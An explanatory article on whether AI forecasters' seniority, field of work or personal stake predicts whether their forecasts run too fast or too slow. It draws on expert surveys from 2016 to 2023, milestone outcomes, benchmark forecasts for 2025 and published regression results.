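# Do seniority, field and personal stake predict which way AI forecasts err?

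## What it means for a forecaster's background to predict an error

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and with what benefit or harm. Machine-learning researchers do it when they answer surveys, economists when they project employment, and company executives when they name a year in an interview. Their forecasts differ widely. Surveys of AI researchers often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median researcher gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2060 in a 2022 survey, and by 2047 in a 2023 survey. This RAND Corporation review, which language models largely drafted and its authors checked, also reports that some heads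 of AI companies expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a related target with a looser definition, within one to four years.

A fact about a forecaster's background justifies adjusting a forecast only if it predicts an error and the direction of that error. Suppose a research funder must plan around twenty AI forecasts and can look up each forecaster's age, field and employer. The funder might move a 65-year-old professor's date a few years earlier, on the grounds that old scientists underrate new methods, or move an executive's date later because executives have something to sell. It might also be right to leave every forecast unchanged.

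The choice is harder because forecasters can be competent in two ways. Superforecasters have been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Domain experts know the subject but may or may not forecast well. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for giving one group's forecasts of AGI's arrival more weight than the other's.

### Which way a forecast errs

A forecast is too slow if it predicted less progress than occurred, and too fast if it predicted more. For a date, the error is the forecast year minus the true year, so someone who said 2030 for an event that happened in 2026 was four years too slow. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke was too fast when he wrote around 1970 that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001. For a quantity such as a test score, a forecast of 40% is too slow if the result is 60%. For prices and error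 rates, where a lower number means more progress, a forecast is too slow if it is higher than the result.

Until human-level AI arrives, every forecast whose year has passed was too early, and forecasts of later years can't yet be scored. Old predictions of human-level AI will therefore show errors in only one direction, whoever made them, even if most forecasts were in truth too late. Forecasts of milestones give the opposite impression, because the milestones that arrive ahead of schedule are scored first. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of experts what research on AI forecasting should tackle first, and validating partly unresolved forecasts ranked among the highest priorities. They also point out that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has no metric of progress towards it. Chess had one, the rating of the best program, and in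 1995 the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended that curve and correctly predicted that a machine would pass the best human player in 1997.

The error of a probability forecast is *p* − *o*, where *p* is the forecast and *o* is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If one forecaster gives an AI system a 20% chance of passing some examination by December, another gives it 80%, and the system passes, their errors are −0.8 and −0.2, so both forecasts were too low. If the system had failed, both would have been too high. On a single yes/no question, every forecast strictly between 0 and 1 errs in the same direction, so nobody can learn from one question that a person or a profession leans towards caution or alarm.

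A lean shows up only as an average over many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to each of ten AI milestones, and six happen. The average forecast is thirty points below the actual frequency, in the direction of expecting progress to be too slow. If 30% had been the right probability each time, six or more milestones would still happen by chance in about one in twenty such sets of ten. That calculation assumes the questions are independent, and AI questions from the same year rarely are, because one strong new model can settle several together. Detecting a ten-point lean takes something like a hundred independent questions with known answers.

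### Bias, noise and lack of information

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all resolved questions (those whose answers are known), where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Some publications add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score.) Squaring removes the sign of the error, so a 30% forecast of something that happened and a 70% forecast of something that did not both score 0.49, although the first was too low and the second too high.

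So two people can have the same Brier score but need quite different corrections to their forecasts. In the invented example below, two of the four events happen.

| Forecaster | Happened | Happened | Did not | Did not | Mean error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Biased | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% | −20 points | 0.13 |
| Noisy | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0 | 0.13 |
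| Uninformed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

The biased forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones as well as the reference forecaster can, but rates every event twenty points lower. Bias here means a consistent lean and doesn't imply bad faith. The noisy forecaster's numbers scatter by twenty points around the reference for reasons unrelated to the events, as they might if the same person answered on a good day and a bad one. The uninformed forecaster has no bias or noise but cannot tell the events apart. Averaging many people's forecasts removes much of the noise if their scatter is independent, but it doesn't reduce a bias they share. A statistical model called BIN (bias, information and noise) estimates the three separately from real forecasts.

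Only the biased forecaster gains from a uniform correction. Adding the same amount *d* to every forecast changes the Brier score by *d*² + 2*dm*, where *m* is the mean error. With *m* = −0.2 and *d* = +0.2, the score improves by 0.04, from 0.13 to 0.09. The same correction worsens the noisy forecaster's score by 0.04 (ignoring that one forecast would go above 100%). If the funder gets the direction wrong and moves the biased forecaster twenty points further down, the score worsens by 0.12, three times what the right correction would have gained. A full-size correction therefore improves the score on average only if the funder is more than 75% sure of the direction, though a smaller one requires less certainty. Direction matters mainly for this reason, since the funder can't correct professors' forecasts knowing only that they are often wrong about AI.

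### Why a gap between groups is not an error

The evidence is usually a group gap, the difference between two groups' typical forecasts on the same question. Suppose younger researchers typically forecast 2035 for some milestone and older ones forecast 2050. This fifteen-year gap doesn't show how far off either group is, or in which direction, because that depends on when the milestone arrives. If it arrives in 2030, both forecasts were too late, the younger group's by five years and the older group's by twenty. If it arrives in 2040, the younger group's forecast was five years too early and the older group's was ten years too late. If it arrives in 2060, both were too early, and the older group's was closer.

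The gap between the two groups' errors is always fifteen years because the true date cancels out. If *a* and *b* are the two forecasts and *t* is the true date, then (*a* − *t*) − (*b* − *t*) = *a* − *b*. The same holds for average probabilities over a common set of questions. The gap therefore doesn't show how far either group is from the truth. If it persists over many questions, at most one group can be unbiased, but the gap doesn't show which, if either. It also doesn't reveal the error that both groups make in the same direction. In the 2030 case, that shared error is five years, and it would remain even if the old researchers' forecast moved to match the young researchers'.

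Some forecasts differ without contradicting each other. Sarma and colleagues describe a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both can be right, since one is forecasting when a capability first exists and the other when it changes the economy. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with the same employer, training and evidence still disagree widely about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. This limits how much correcting for background could achieve, because even a real tendency in a group is only an average, and the particular professor whose forecast a funder is reading may not share it.

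### Four suspicions and what would confirm them

Clarke voiced the best-known suspicion about older forecasters in a 1962 essay, which the blog Fabius Maximus reprinted as *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). He wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, but "when he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." His example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom but made fun of people who hoped to harness its energy. The first chain reaction started in Chicago in 1942, five years after Rutherford died. Clarke defined "elderly" as over thirty in physics and mathematics, and sometimes over forty in other fields. He was half joking, but a test of his claim needs some threshold, and his would count most professors as elderly.

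If Clarke was right about AI, then the achievements to which senior researchers gave low probabilities should come true much more often than those probabilities implied, while their high probabilities should hold up. There is a second requirement, which his anecdotes cannot meet. Junior researchers' low probabilities must do better. Otherwise the pattern concerns the word "impossible" and has nothing to do with age. Clarke's own explanation even points away from age. Failures of imagination happen, he argued, when the vital facts are still undiscovered, and he thought that as late as 1940 almost all scientists would have laughed at the idea of releasing atomic energy by bringing two pieces of metal together. That is lack of information, and young and old had it in common. (Clarke was past fifty when he gave his date of 2001 for ultra-intelligent machines. He erred in the fast direction, though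 his law covers what is possible and leaves timing out.)

People often conflate Clarke's law with a remark about generations by the physicist Max Planck. In the English text of his *Scientific Autobiography* that Today in Science History reproduces, a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" already used to it. In another passage, on a University of St Andrews page, he wrote that "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul." Planck was describing how scientists accept a discovery that someone has already made. Applying his remark to forecasts requires the further assumption that people who never took up a new method will also expect too little from it. It then predicts that people who built careers on older methods will tend to forecast progress that is too slow, that individuals will revise their forecasts very little, and that the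 field's average will move mainly as newcomers replace veterans. The HLMI surveys already seem to conflict with the last prediction. Deaths and retirements cannot shift a field's median forecast by thirteen years in one year, so either people changed their minds or the later survey reached different people.

Some evidence supports the first half of the argument, the reluctance to move. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports a study in which older scientists produced fewer disruptive ideas than younger ones. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, just before deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) took over the field. They measured how closely each person's new papers resembled the old ones. Researchers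 with more past success, or with established teams, changed course more slowly. After 2013, a resemblance score ten points higher on a hundred-point scale was associated with a loss of one to two percentile points in citations. Before then, it was associated with essentially no loss.

This evidence concerns what people work on, which may differ from what they expect. A statistician can keep publishing on old methods because they attract grants and students, while privately expecting neural networks to do better. It is also unclear whether age itself is the cause. Bao and colleagues cite research on plate tectonics in which senior geologists accepted the new theory sooner than their juniors. James Evans, a co-author of the study of older scientists, offers a social explanation in the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*. He says admirers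 push well-known scholars back to the work that made them well known. If the cause is this kind of incumbency, a stake in things staying as they are, then a famous forty-year-old should be slower to accept new ideas than an obscure sixty-year-old, and a table of forecasts by age would not separate the effect of incumbency from that of age.

The suspicion that insiders promote their own product has no single source, but Sarma and colleagues state it carefully. They note that the companies that invest most in AI often have the boldest timelines, so the spending and the forecasts reinforce each other and cannot count as independent confirmation. If insiders are promoting their product, employees' and investors' capability forecasts should prove too early, and should be earlier in public than in anonymous surveys. Forecasting earlier dates than outsiders is not enough to show promotion, because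 insiders also see results first, and early dates that come true are a sign that they had better information. On risk, promotion could bias forecasts either way. A company might play down the dangers to keep customers and regulators calm, or play them up to make the product sound powerful, so researchers need to specify which they expect before looking at the data.

The last suspicion is that people predict AI will arrive within their own lifetime. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly traces this suspicion to a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes had looked for people who had publicly predicted that minds would be uploaded into computers, and compared their dates with the years in which they would turn seventy. The two matched, according to the account Kelly quotes, but Maes kept no data. Kelly collected predictions of the "singularity",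 the arrival of superhuman AI, and found that half of them fell before the forecaster's death, assuming everyone lives to a hundred. The finding is weak because that assumption gives a thirty-year-old a window of seventy years.

Under Maes's stronger version, a thirty-year-old should put the event about forty years away and a sixty-year-old about ten, so age and predicted waiting time should have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 for predictions of human-level AI. Wishful thinking of this kind would make older forecasters predict dates that are too early, whereas Clarke's and Planck's claims imply that they predict dates that are too late. A near-zero correlation could therefore mean that age does not matter or that the two biases cancel out. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing people of the same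 age who differ in how much they hope to gain from living to see human-level AI.

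## Measure first the error that all groups share

The error that all groups share can be much larger than the gap between them. Suppose that in 2016 older AI researchers had expected machines to produce publishable mathematics by 2065, and younger ones by 2055. Machines were doing roughly that by 2026. A funder who moved the older researchers' date to 2055 would have cut the error from 39 years to 29, and no adjustment for age, field or employer would have removed the remaining 29.

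The funder can also use the overall score to decide which group to adjust. That is the group with the later dates if all groups' forecasts were too late, and the group with the earlier dates if they were all too early.

Measuring the shared error requires many questions with known answers, and having more people answer each question doesn't reduce the number needed. The surveys of AI researchers supply some of these questions, because they cover dozens of specific tasks as well as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

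### The 2016 forecasts and what happened

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked when each of 32 milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. At least 24 people answered about each milestone. Every respondent gave three points on a probability curve, and Grace and colleagues averaged the curves. Each forecast date below is the point where the average curve passes 50%, counted from mid-2016.

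| Milestone | Forecast date | Actual date | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | mid-2019 | after February 2023 | too fast, by over 3 years |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | early 2020 | July 2019 | too slow, by 6 months |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | early 2022 | after February 2023 | too fast, by over 1 year |
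| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | early 2024 | by February 2023 | too slow, by at least 1 year |
| Write simple Python code from examples | mid-2024 | by February 2023 | too slow, by at least 1 year |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | early 2025 | March 2020 | too slow, by 5 years |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | mid-2049 | unsettled | not yet known |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | early 2050 | November 2025 | too slow, by 24 years |
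| Produce publishable mathematics | late 2059 | 2026 | too slow, by 33 years |

The poker and Atari dates come from *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a 2019 follow-up survey. Zhang and colleagues credit the poker milestone to Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, and the Atari milestone to DeepMind's Agent57. The February 2023 entries are the judgements of Levermore (2023), who reviewed all 32 milestones.

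The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, where the best human score was 90.

The milestone for publishable mathematics is harder to date, because the 2016 wording requires machines to think up theorems as well as prove them, routinely and autonomously. The date in the table is based on proofs that AI systems had produced by early 2026 for several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A strict judge could object that the machines had not thought up those theorems themselves. But even if machines took another five years to meet the full wording, the forecast would be 28 years too slow.

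The novel milestone may never have a clear date, because the 2016 question describes a book good enough to make the bestseller list, and no single event settles whether a book is that good. Zhang and colleagues changed the wording in 2019 to a novel that actually reaches the list.

### Did cognitive tasks come early and physical ones late?

Milestones that arrive early are the first to get a date in the table, which may be why it seems to support that reading. If the Putnam and publishable mathematics had been on course for 2050 and 2059, their rows would have no arrival date yet, like the novel's.

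A fairer test checks every milestone on a single date, and Levermore's list makes this possible for February 2023. He used the plain median answers of the respondents who gave years, so his forecast dates differ somewhat from those above, and he allowed laboratories a year to build and disclose what had become feasible. By the median answers, eight milestones had at least an even chance of having arrived, and four of them had. The other 24 had less than an even chance, and six of them had arrived.

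The four that failed to arrive were laundry folding and three games: StarCraft II, Angry Birds, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after twenty minutes of practice. The six that arrived early were transcription, writing Python code, two kinds of question answering, explaining a program's moves in a game, and showing a filmed scene from a new angle. Levermore sums up that text generation and coding went faster than forecast, and games and robotics slower. This is not a split between mental and physical tasks, since StarCraft is as cognitive as anything on the list.

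Part of the explanation may be effort. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Angry Birds might have been feasible for years but that no large laboratory had tried it, since academic groups with little computing power had won most of the annual contests. The contest's organisers thought the task itself was hard. Language models, however, learned to answer questions through general training, so nobody had to work specifically towards the question-answering milestones.

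There is little evidence on physical tasks. The 2016 list has only three: laundry, assembling any LEGO set (forecast for late 2024) and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot (early 2028). Only laundry's forecast date had passed when Levermore scored the list, and it missed his one-year allowance by about a month.

### No overall lean by 2023

Levermore estimated that the respondents had expected about nine of the 32 milestones to have happened by February 2023, and he counted ten that had. Their Brier score was 0.21. It rose to 0.27 when he multiplied their expected waiting times by 1.5, and to 0.29 when he divided them by 1.5, so either uniform correction would have made the forecasts worse.

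The score of 0.21 is no better than a forecaster would have got by giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that came true, although nobody could have known that share in advance. Levermore's method also rounded most forecasts down to the nearest stated probability, which probably made the researchers' score worse. The researchers were about right on how many milestones would be met, but much worse at predicting which ones.

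A count by Zhang and colleagues a year earlier leaned slightly the other way, with fewer milestones reached than forecast. The 2016 respondents' forecasts implied that 3.92 milestones would be reached by January 2022, with a 95% interval from one to seven, but only two were. The 2019 respondents' forecasts implied 1.65, and one was reached. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these counts don't establish that researchers expected the milestones too early.

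One count found that two milestones had been met, and another, thirteen months later, found ten. AI moved quickly in that year, but the judges also used different standards. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models could already meet several of the language milestones, but left them unresolved because nobody had run the specific test. Levermore used his own judgment and gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for his total. They disagree in the opposite direction on the Atari milestone, which Levermore marks as unmet three years after the date Zhang and colleagues say DeepMind met it.

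Even the forecast dates depend on how the survey answers are averaged. Grace and colleagues averaged the 2016 answers about Atari and got early 2025, while Zhang and colleagues averaged the same answers differently and got late 2033. If March 2020 is the right outcome, both dates are too late, but the second error is nearly three times the first. Anyone who wants to correct for a shared error should first check that a different method would not change its size in years.

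### The later surveys

Forecasting closer to the event did not always help. In autumn 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a large sample of people at the centre of the field, whose typical forecast gave even odds of reaching the Atari milestone by 2024. DeepMind announced Agent57, which reached it, about half a year later, so the typical forecast was four years too slow.

Still, the 2019 forecasts for mathematics had moved in the right direction. The 2019 respondents expected 13 of the 18 repeated milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had, even though the new question required public achievement, not just feasibility. The Putnam date came forward by 29 years and the novel by 25, to 2034. Publishable mathematics, the milestone with the largest error in the table, came forward by only 12 years.

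The same thing happened after ChatGPT, when researchers brought forward their dates for language tasks but not for mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys from summer 2022 and October 2023. Of the 32 tasks in both, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year earlier. Among respondents who answered in years, the forecast for writing a bestselling novel moved about six years closer, and the one for answering questions with no definite answer moved about five. The forecast for publishable mathematics did not move. An earlier version of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives that forecast in 2023 as 22 years away, or about 2045, which was about 19 years too late. The forecast for solving a long-unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize one, was 27 years.

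Of the 18 tasks that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had later forecast dates in the newer surveys, which complicates the conclusion that researchers have been steadily catching up. Some of this shift is a reasonable response to machines still being unable to do the tasks. Some is probably an artefact, since the newer surveys repeated every 2016 task whether or not a machine had already done it, and a question about how many years remain has no natural answer for a task already achieved, such as poker in 2023.

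### Thirteen years in one survey

Nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet, but the changes between surveys give some idea of how large a shared error can be. The year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The last two dates are 13 years apart, so if HLMI arrives, at least one of them will be off by six and a half years or more.

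The 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the same method. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half the respondents gave the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% at 37 years in the 2022 survey of 461 people and at 24 years in the 2023 survey of 1,714 people.

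The jump most likely reflects a shift in opinion across the field during a year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of it could come from a change in who answered, since Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues invited authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two. But the dates given in 2023 by respondents from the original two venues differed from the others' by only three months. Among people who answered in years, the 2023 dates were 12.5 years closer than the 2022 ones, with a 95% interval of 7.6 to 17.4.

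Forecasts can also move later. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 of the 2016 respondents in 2019, and that group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

The largest gap between background groups that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report for 2023 is eleven years, between researchers who took their first degree in Asia and everyone else. The whole field's forecast shifted by more than that in about fifteen months. A funder who adjusted the 2022 forecasts for region would have addressed the smaller problem.

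Researchers' forecasts for mathematics were decades too late, but this does not necessarily mean that their HLMI forecasts are too late as well. In the 2019 data, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between how early people expected milestones and how early they expected HLMI. Respondents apparently did not base their HLMI dates on a general sense of how fast milestones are reached.

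### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI benchmark scores and other indicators for the end of 2025. These forecasts have the advantage of a short horizon and mostly numerical answers, and the research group Epoch AI reviewed the results. The 421 forecasters mostly had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so the group expected much faster progress than the researchers in the surveys above.

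The last column below is the forecast gain as a share of the actual gain. Below 100% is too slow.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of gain forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
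| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |

Two of the five benchmark medians were almost exactly right, and the median for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Epoch AI's later page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited in that benchmark rejected correct solutions. This may have held scores down, though Epoch AI's earlier review doubted that flawed questions explained the shortfall. The big miss was Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Epoch AI gathers from the reasons a few dozen people wrote down that some did not extrapolate the existing trend, and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking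 ability, which was a mistaken forecast about corporate behaviour.

Revenue forecasts were further off. An out-of-date starting figure explains some of the error, but Epoch AI calculates that starting from a current figure and assuming it would triple would still have given only about $19 billion. Forecasters also underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. These are closely related decisions by one company, so they are weaker evidence than three independent questions would be.

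Epoch AI also compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Even a crowd that expected unusually fast progress underestimated revenue by almost half. Moving more cautious forecasters towards that crowd's median would have removed only a small part of their error.

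### How steady the shared error is

The shared error isn't steady enough to justify one correction for all forecasts. Since 2016, researchers have mostly expected slower progress in language, coding and mathematics than occurred, and by 2026 some of these errors were very large. On games they erred in both directions. The one clear result for robots is laundry, which researchers expected too early. A funder who moved every date earlier by the same factor would improve the forecasts for mathematics but make those for robots worse.

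How far ahead a forecast looks seems to matter as much as its subject. Forecasters predicting FrontierMath scores one year ahead could extend a recent trend from an existing score, and they were off by less than a point. Researchers predicting when AI would produce publishable mathematics had no such trend and were off by decades. This suggests leaving short-range benchmark forecasts mostly uncorrected and reserving any correction for distant, loosely defined achievements in fields where models are already improving quickly.

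Evidence from outside the researcher surveys is mixed too. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found only weak and inconclusive evidence of bias. In a 2022 tournament, however, both superforecasters and domain experts predicted slower progress on AI benchmarks than occurred.

The milestones provide less independent evidence than their number implies. Large neural networks trained in broadly similar ways achieved the transcription, question answering, Python code and Putnam milestones, so a researcher who underestimated that one development in 2016 would have predicted all four too late. We can't tell from the record whether the field habitually underestimates progress or made one mistake that affected many forecasts. If it was one mistake, researchers may since have corrected it (the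 jump in HLMI dates is some evidence that they have), and a funder who now moves their dates earlier could be correcting the same error twice.

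## Test seniority in the surveys of AI researchers

Seniority could explain some of the forecast error that is not shared by all groups. Clarke and Planck give reasons to expect later dates from senior researchers, but if people tend to forecast AI within their own lifetime, senior researchers would give earlier dates. AI researchers forecast HLMI, or something close to it, in surveys in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023, and none of the surveys showed a clear link between career length and forecast dates. There may be no link, or the surveys may have had too few people to detect one. Published regressions for 2016 and 2019 make it possible to calculate how large a link could still exist.

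### Career length and citations in 2016

Grace and colleagues measured seniority as years since the start of a PhD. They took the natural logarithm of the number of years each respondent expected to wait for a 50% chance of HLMI and ran a regression, which estimates how the answer changes with one characteristic while holding the others fixed. On a log scale, the gap between 10 and 20 years equals the gap between 50 and 100, so a few people who answer in centuries can't dominate the result. The regression expresses seniority and citations in standard deviations. One standard deviation of seniority was about eight years, judging by the career lengths that Grace and colleagues report.

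Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient *b* gives the ratio of expected waits. For seniority, *b* is 0.097 and the ratio is 1.10, so researchers one standard deviation more senior expected a 10% longer wait. The 95% interval for *b* (*b* ± 1.96 standard errors) is −0.160 to 0.353, or ratios of 0.85 to 1.42.

| 2016 survey | Coefficient (standard error) | Ratio of waits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
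| Seniority, one standard deviation more | +0.097 (0.131) | 1.10 | 0.85 to 1.42 |
| Log citations, one standard deviation more | −0.103 (0.133) | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.17 |
| Female | −0.255 (0.394) | 0.78 | 0.36 to 1.68 |
| First degree in Europe, not Asia | +0.518 (0.215) | 1.68 | 1.10 to 2.56 |
| First degree in North America, not Asia | +1.050 (0.208) | 2.86 | 1.90 to 4.30 |
| Question asks for years, not probabilities | −0.341 (0.168) | 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.99 |

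Grace and colleagues conclude that neither seniority nor citations predicted HLMI dates. Neither relationship was statistically significant, but the confidence interval for seniority includes effects large enough to matter to a funder. If the average researcher expects HLMI in 40 years, the data are consistent with colleagues eight years more senior typically expecting it in as few as 34 years or as many as 57. Funders usually compare people further apart in seniority, such as a doctoral student and a professor with 24 more years of experience. If every eight years has the same proportional effect, the professor's expected wait could be anywhere from 38% shorter than the student's to almost three times as long.

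The regression holds citations fixed, so the seniority coefficient compares researchers who have equally many citations but careers of different lengths. The senior one has therefore collected citations more slowly. Clarke was writing about the distinguished elderly scientist, who has both a long career and many citations. For someone one standard deviation above average on both, the two coefficients cancel almost exactly (0.097 − 0.103 = −0.006), and the expected wait is within 1% of the average researcher's.

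### The signs reverse in 2019

In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, 289 researchers forecast human-level machine intelligence. This is a somewhat easier target, reached when machines together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Zhang and colleagues ran one regression on demographic facts, one on professional facts, and one on both plus the wording of the question.

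| 2019 survey | Regression | Coefficient (standard error) | Ratio of waits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since first degree | demographic | −0.089 (0.077) | 0.91 | 0.79 to 1.06 |
| Log citations | professional | +0.046 (0.106) | 1.05 | 0.85 to 1.29 |
| Academic workplace | professional | +0.087 (0.174) | 1.09 | 0.78 to 1.53 |
| First degree in Asia, not North America | demographic | −0.472 (0.229) | 0.62 | 0.40 to 0.98 |
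| Question asks for years, not probabilities | combined | −0.570 (0.195) | 0.57 | 0.39 to 0.83 |

Researchers with more seniority now expected a shorter wait, and those with more citations expected a longer one. Both results reverse the 2016 pattern, but chance alone would often produce a reversal this large. In the combined regression the two effects nearly cancel again (−0.070 for years since degree and +0.084 for citations), so the distinguished elderly researcher's expected wait is about 1% above the average.

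The two seniority estimates can be pooled roughly by converting each to the effect of ten more years of career and giving more weight to the more precise one. (A standard deviation in 2019 was about six and a half years, judging by the spread of graduation dates.) In the pooled estimate, researchers with ten more years of career forecast a 5% shorter wait, with an interval from 21% shorter to 15% longer. A 40-year forecast would become 38 years, with an interval from 32 to 46. This interval is only a guide, because the surveys counted careers from different starting points and defined the target differently. Still, a large effect in either direction is unlikely, at least over a decade of seniority.

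Differences between individuals are far larger. The standard error on years since degree implies that a typical answer in 2019 differed from the regression's prediction by a factor of about 3.7. Two researchers of the same age, sex and region could easily expect waits of 15 and 55 years, and a ten-year age difference would explain little of a gap that size. Researchers may not realise how much they differ. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, reports that more than half of the 2016 respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

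For the 2019 results, the table is more reliable than the text, where Zhang and colleagues read log coefficients as percentages. They say that Asia-trained researchers forecast 49% shorter waits, but the correct figure is 38% or 39%, depending on the regression. For people who answered in years, they give 57% instead of 43%.

They also ask readers to mention that none of their significant results would remain significant after Holm's correction, which guards against false positives from running many tests. The correction requires the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect) to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The combined regression has 16 terms, so the threshold is about 0.003, and the smallest p-value, for wording, is nearly 0.004. Seniority was not significant even without the correction, but the correction weakens the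 2019 evidence on region.

### Where researchers took their first degree

The 2016 survey was large enough to detect a big gap, because it detected one between regions. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. The gap between China and the United States was wider, at 28 years against 76. The North American forecast remains 2.86 times as long as the Asian one after adjusting for seniority, citations, gender and wording, and this result would easily pass Holm's correction.

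The gap has since shrunk. In 2019, North American respondents predicted a wait about 1.6 times as long as Asian respondents did. The 11-year gap in 2023 is smaller still, though it compares Asia-trained respondents with everyone else, not only with North Americans.

The 2016 gap also depended heavily on the question. The two groups gave almost identical answers for when machines could do a truck driver's whole job, 10.2 and 10.6 years. For surgeons, the Asian group said 31 years and the North American group 41. For AI researchers, European-trained respondents gave the shortest forecast, 80 years, against 109 in the Asian group and 124 in the North American one. The forecast for retail sales staff should be the first to show which group was closer, since the Asian date was about 2026 and the North American one about 2036.

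Regional differences can also look like effects of seniority. Asia-trained researchers made up about 30% of respondents in 2016 and 39% in 2019, which suggests that they are more common among recent entrants. A funder who compared the raw forecasts of young and old researchers might then find that the young expect HLMI sooner and attribute the difference to age. The regressions avoid this by including both region and seniority. However, they use the place of a first degree as a proxy for where someone comes from, and Zhang and colleagues cite an error rate of up to 20% for it.

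### Did the veterans move?

In the 2022 survey, years of experience had little or no correlation with when respondents expected HLMI. The trend line through the individual answers showed people with longer careers expecting it slightly later. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field or citation count.

These two results count against applying Planck's remark to forecasts. If newcomers alone had caused the 13-year jump between the surveys, a clear gap by experience should have appeared in 2023. It didn't, so veterans' forecasts apparently moved about as far as newcomers' did. But the veterans who answer a survey about the future of AI may be the ones most willing to change their minds.

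The 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 don't settle the matter, because the median answers moved in opposite directions depending on how they were given. Among the 27 who answered in years, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, which brings the date forward by about four years. Among the 22 who answered in probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, which suggests a later date. People did revise their answers, but some of the change may be noise from answering the same question twice.

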